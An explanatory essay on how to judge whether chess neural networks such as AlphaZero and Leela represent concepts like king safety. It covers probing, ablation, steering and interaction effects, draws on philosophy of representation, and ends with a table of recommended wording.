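Probes, extracted features and concept vectors all provide some evidence that a network has a concept. How much evidence is enough depends on what the concept has to explain. Building a display of king safety from a network's activations requires only a good probe. Explaining why the network scores one position above another requires more evidence, because the network may not use the information the probe detects.

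### Four standards

Philosophers have long asked what makes a state of the brain represent something instead of merely varying with it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned their answers into tests for neural networks. Harding's examples are language models, but the tests also suit a value network, whose task is to predict results. They suggest four standards, from weakest to strongest:

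1. A probe can decode the concept from the activations.
2. The network uses the information, so removing it makes the output worse.
3. Changing the information changes the output in the way the concept predicts.
4. The network can be wrong about the concept, and correcting the mistake improves the output.

Harding's own criteria are information, use and misrepresentation. The test of changing the information comes from the same framework.

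Many things carry information without representing anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree does not use them to keep track of it. Decodability also has no natural threshold. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that no particular r² separates having a concept from lacking it, and Harding thinks where to draw such lines depends on what people want to explain.

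The position with the mate on e8 also illustrates the other standards. Suppose one direction in a layer encodes g, whether a black piece guards e8. To test whether the network uses g, a researcher changes the activations so that probes for g become uncertain while the predictions of probes for other concepts barely change. Harding recommends checking several probes for g, because nobody knows how the later layers use the information, and a single probe might miss a second copy of it.

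The output must also get worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" rather than "are". Without the information about singular and plural, the model should become unsure which to choose. If it switched to "was", the researcher would probably have disturbed something else. In the chess example, removing g should make the value less accurate where White's rook could otherwise give mate, and hardly matter elsewhere.

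The third standard requires a specific change in the output, so setting g to 0 instead of 1 should raise White's value when the rook and pawns make the mate possible. The Othello experiments met this standard, because shifting the activations for a disc from "mine" to "yours" changed the predicted moves as the rules require.

For the fourth, suppose the bishop on c6 guards e8, but the network computes g as 0.1 instead of 1. The mate detector from the third section, h = max(0, r + p − g − 1), then gives 0.9, and the network overrates White's position. Setting g to 1 reduces h to 0 and corrects the value, so the network had misrepresented whether Black guards e8.

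This last test requires a right answer, and there is one for whether a square is guarded but not for most engine terms. In the 12 positions where White could take Black's queen and the probe overshot Stockfish's score, adjusting the activations to bring the probe's output closer to that score would probably make AlphaZero's value less accurate. A network can be wrong about whether a piece attacks the queen, but giving that attack a different weight from Stockfish's isn't necessarily an error.

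### Changing one concept and nothing else

These tests assume that a researcher can change one concept without changing the others. McGrath and colleagues doubt that this is generally possible in chess, and give the example of a pinned queen. A queen is pinned if moving it off a line would expose its own king to attack. Removing the pin requires moving the queen, the king or the attacker, or putting another piece in between, and each of these also changes mobility, threats or king safety.

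Changing the activations instead of the board only partly avoids this difficulty, since the same activations carry many concepts. Harding suggests training probes for the other concepts that might matter and checking that the change barely affects their predictions. Random changes of the same size give a baseline for how much effect to expect. Researchers can't check every concept, but further probes take little compute because the network doesn't have to process the positions again.

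If mobility and space always rise and fall together in a network's activations, no experiment on those activations can determine which of them the network uses. Harding allows that there may then be no fact about which property the network represents. That conclusion is reasonable for chess too, and reporting that the network uses "mobility or space" would be more accurate than choosing the more familiar name.

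### Dennett's queen

A program can also behave as if it followed a rule that nobody could find inside it. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a programmer's remark that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board, but the program contained no statement of this rule.

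Shannon's formula can produce the same habit. After each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, both have 29 legal moves, counting each side as if it were to move. The formula gives these scores to two possible next moves for White:

| White's move | White's legal moves | Black's legal moves | Score in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | +1.3 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −0.2 |

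The queen gains moves on h5 and takes away three of Black's pawn moves, while the knight blocks White's queen and a pawn. Without a search, a program using this formula would choose the queen move, scoring it a pawn and a half higher, although most teachers recommend the knight. The formula has a term for mobility but none for early queen moves, so there is no separate rule to find or remove. Removing the mobility term would stop the program from choosing the queen move for this reason, but it would also change much of its other play.

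*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) applies Dennett's argument to current research on neural networks. Smith argues against assuming that a network must have an explicit feature for everything it seems to know. A program can rank moves using a stated rule, a search or a network, but only a program with a stated rule clearly represents its reasons explicitly. Smith therefore recommends studying what parts of a network do before deciding what they represent.

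### Which moves each layer prefers

One study of a Leela Chess Zero network measured preferences of this kind directly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines a transformer with 15 layers that feed two outputs, a policy head that gives each move a probability and a value head that predicts the result. The study passes each layer's activations through the policy head, as if the layers in between had added nothing, to see which moves the network would choose at that stage. For a Stockfish 8 term c, the layer's preference is then

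preference = Σ p(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

where p(m) is the probability of move m and the sum covers all legal moves.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. One raises the player's king safety by 40 centipawns and the other lowers it by 30. If a layer gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = +12 centipawns. Choosing at random would give +5, so the change from layer to layer is more informative than the value at any one layer.

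The study measured this for 93 Stockfish terms and their variants in 10,000 positions from computer games. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The last layers shifted towards moves that keep one's own king safe and reduce the opponent's threats.

The calculation uses only move probabilities and Stockfish's code, which runs outside the network, so it can show that a layer prefers certain moves but not that it represents the concept behind them. A layer could score high on king safety because it favours castling, even if no direction in its activations represents king safety. Shannon's formula similarly favours early queen moves without having a term for them.

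The policy's growing preference for safety across layers also does not show how much king safety adds to the value. The study collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which some earlier layer's top move is the solution but the final layer's is not. In 68.3% of them the network ends up choosing a quiet move. Yet in 97.0% of cases the value head scores the position after the solution higher than the position after the chosen move.

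The policy and value heads agree when they evaluate the same position. Before the solution is played, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average. Averaging the win chances after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives 23.0%. The value head identifies most of the wins only after the solution is played, when its average estimate rises to 75.6%.

To test whether the preference for safety causes these failures, the study shifted the network's activations along "steering" directions. Each term's direction was the one that changes the final preference for that term fastest, averaged over many positions. Shifting activations in the second-to-last layer against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats raised the share of 10,000 ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering toward less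 caution improved results for all four safety-related terms, and for three of them the gains were well above the average for 50 random directions.

This is good evidence that something related to safe play influences the choice of move. It is weaker evidence that the network stores Stockfish's threats term, because one can calculate the direction that changes a preference fastest whether or not the network stores the term. The direction might also just favour captures, checks and sacrifices, which begin 98.3% of the solutions. In the study's test of this possibility, three of the four terms worked better than their links to such moves would predict.

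The forgotten puzzles are also relevant to whether something must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. In these puzzles, the network carries information about the solution's later moves. Cutting a single link between two relevant squares in one attention head made the correct first move much less likely in over 10% of them. The network thus computes part of the solution and uses it but still plays the wrong move, and where that information is already right, correcting it would not help.

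*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion on similar grounds, arguing that neither correct representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. That restriction seems useful for a network with two heads, because the same activations could matter for choosing moves and have no effect on the value, and a claim that leaves out the task would hide the difference. The objection to the misrepresentation criterion is stronger, and testing for misrepresentation may work better as a way to find where an error arises than as a condition for every concept.

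### Can a distributed network have separate beliefs?

Dennett's program had explicit parts and a habit that was not written into any of them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether some networks have separate beliefs. When people explain behavior in everyday life, they treat a belief or desire as a distinct state with a meaning, which can cause one action and play no part in another. In one of the paper's examples, Alice wants to send email and to talk to her research assistant. Both are reasons to go to the office, but possibly only the second made her go.

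Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. The network learned all 16 and also accepted "Cats have legs", which it had not been trained on. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. The two networks differed in many weights, and no part of the second could be identified as holding the extra statement. They argued that because each weight helps to store many statements, it makes no sense to ask whether one particular belief caused an answer.

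Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

One reply accepts the network but denies that it rules out beliefs, because to say that someone has a belief is to describe how they act and reason, and this assumes nothing about the machinery inside. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* makes a related point about such arguments, that leaving middle-sized objects out of a theory does not imply that there are no tables or chairs. On this view, an engine could value king safety even if no part of it represented king safety. But saying that it does would describe how the engine evaluates positions without specifying how it calculates the values.

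Ramsey and colleagues anticipated another reply, that the network might store its statements separately in a way that is hard to see. Comparing weights is a poor test of this, because two copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights would also differ throughout, even if they computed the same quantities along different directions. Linear probes, which can separate features that share every unit, have since made the reply more plausible.

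However, probes measure activations, which describe the current position, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were asking about lasting knowledge, which is in the weights. A direction for king safety can show that the network represents how safe a king is now. The knowledge that safety is worth something lies in how the later layers use that direction. If the direction's effect depends on many other features, there may be no separate part of the network that holds this knowledge, even though the direction is easy to find.

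### When the average effect is zero

The story about Alice depends on being able to say which desire caused her action. When a network multiplies two features, it may not be possible to say which feature caused the output. The earlier product network, where a and b are independent and equally often +1 and −1, can be compared with a network that adds them. "Removing" a feature here means replacing it with its average, 0.

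| Test | v = a + b | v = a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a from −1 to +1 when b is +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Effect of raising a from −1 to +1 when b is −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Average effect of raising a | +2 | 0 |
| Mean squared error after removing a | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error after removing b | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error after removing both | 2 | 1 |

In the network that multiplies, raising a helps in half of the positions and hurts in the other half, so the average effect is zero, although a affects the value in every position. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the network ignores a. A feature like this would also have no steering direction in the Leela study, because the rate at which a × b changes with a is b, which averages zero.

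Removing a does show that the network uses it, because the error rises whether the value goes up or down. But this test cannot distinguish the two networks, because the error is 1 in both. Removing both features at once does distinguish them. In the network that adds, the two errors add up to 2, while in the network that multiplies, the error stays at 1 because removing the second feature has no effect once the first is gone.

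The comparison of errors works this neatly only when the features are independent. The difference between the first two rows measures the interaction more directly. It is 0 for the sum and 4 for the product, and correlation between the features does not change it.

For a value network, researchers should therefore report the effect of a concept separately for different contexts, and how much it varies within each. Some obvious contexts come from Stockfish's formula for king danger, such as whether the attacker still has a queen. For example, researchers could report that raising king safety by a fixed amount adds 0.3 to the score with queens on the board and 0.05 without them. They should use the score before the final tanh, because the tanh shrinks every effect when one side is winning easily.

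Intervening on several parts of a network at once can also reveal backups. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cutting the link mentioned above removed the correct move from first place at the second-to-last layer in 29.9% of a selected group of forgotten puzzles. Also cutting a similar link in the next layer raised this to 44.4%. The second link partly backs up the first, so cutting only one understates how much the network relies on the information they carry.

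### Taking a fork apart

Researchers can also vary two features on the board. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. Litman took forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen together, and edited the positions so that the same move only gave check or only attacked the queen. A king can't be taken off the board, so Litman moved it to the nearest suitable safe square, which also changed the king's surroundings.

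Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the move's raw score changed. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the typical depth of the computation. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this depth towards later layers for every type of move. The table gives the shift in layers and includes the network's best alternative to the fork for comparison.

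| Piece | Fork | Check only | Attack on queen only | Best other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Litman observes that the knight fork's shift exceeds the check and the queen attack combined, which fits the idea that a fork is more than the sum of its parts. By the same comparison, a rook fork would be less than the sum of its parts, since 0.34 + 0.29 is more than 0.52. But moves without a fork shift as well, so adding the two middle columns counts this general shift twice. A fairer estimate is

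interaction = fork − check only − queen only + best other move

This gives 0.41 for the knight, 0.30 for the bishop and 0.15 for the rook. The estimates are rough because the best other move differs from the original in more than the two attacks.

The experiment measures where in the network the computation happens and how that changes with rating, but not how much a fork adds to the predicted result. A researcher could use the same design to measure that, by recording a network's value with the fork, with each attack alone and with neither, then calculating the interaction in the same way.

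### Choosing the word

"Contains" is the strongest of the usual words, because readers are likely to take it as covering all the others. Evidence for it should meet the first three standards, and also the fourth where the concept has a right answer. Anyone who uses the word should also define the concept and state the kind of positions tested, since a network could contain "a black piece guards e8" without containing Stockfish's king safety. The table uses king safety as its example and adds "prefers", which describes moves rather than activations.

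| Wording | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The network **encodes** king safety | A probe predicts it on new positions, and does better than probes of the raw board, an untrained network and the network's value alone | A high r² without these comparisons |
| The network **uses** king safety | Removing the information, with other concepts nearly unchanged, makes the value less accurate where king safety should matter | A successful probe |
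| The network **weighs** king safety | Raising it by a fixed amount changes the value by a similar amount whatever the other terms are; otherwise, a separate weight for each context | A regression weight or an average effect |
| The network **prefers** safe moves | Its move probabilities favour moves that raise king safety, compared with a random choice of legal moves | A direction for king safety in the activations |
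| The network **contains** the concept of king safety | It encodes and uses king safety as defined, changing the information moves the value as the concept predicts, and correcting any clear mistakes improves the value | Any one of the results above |
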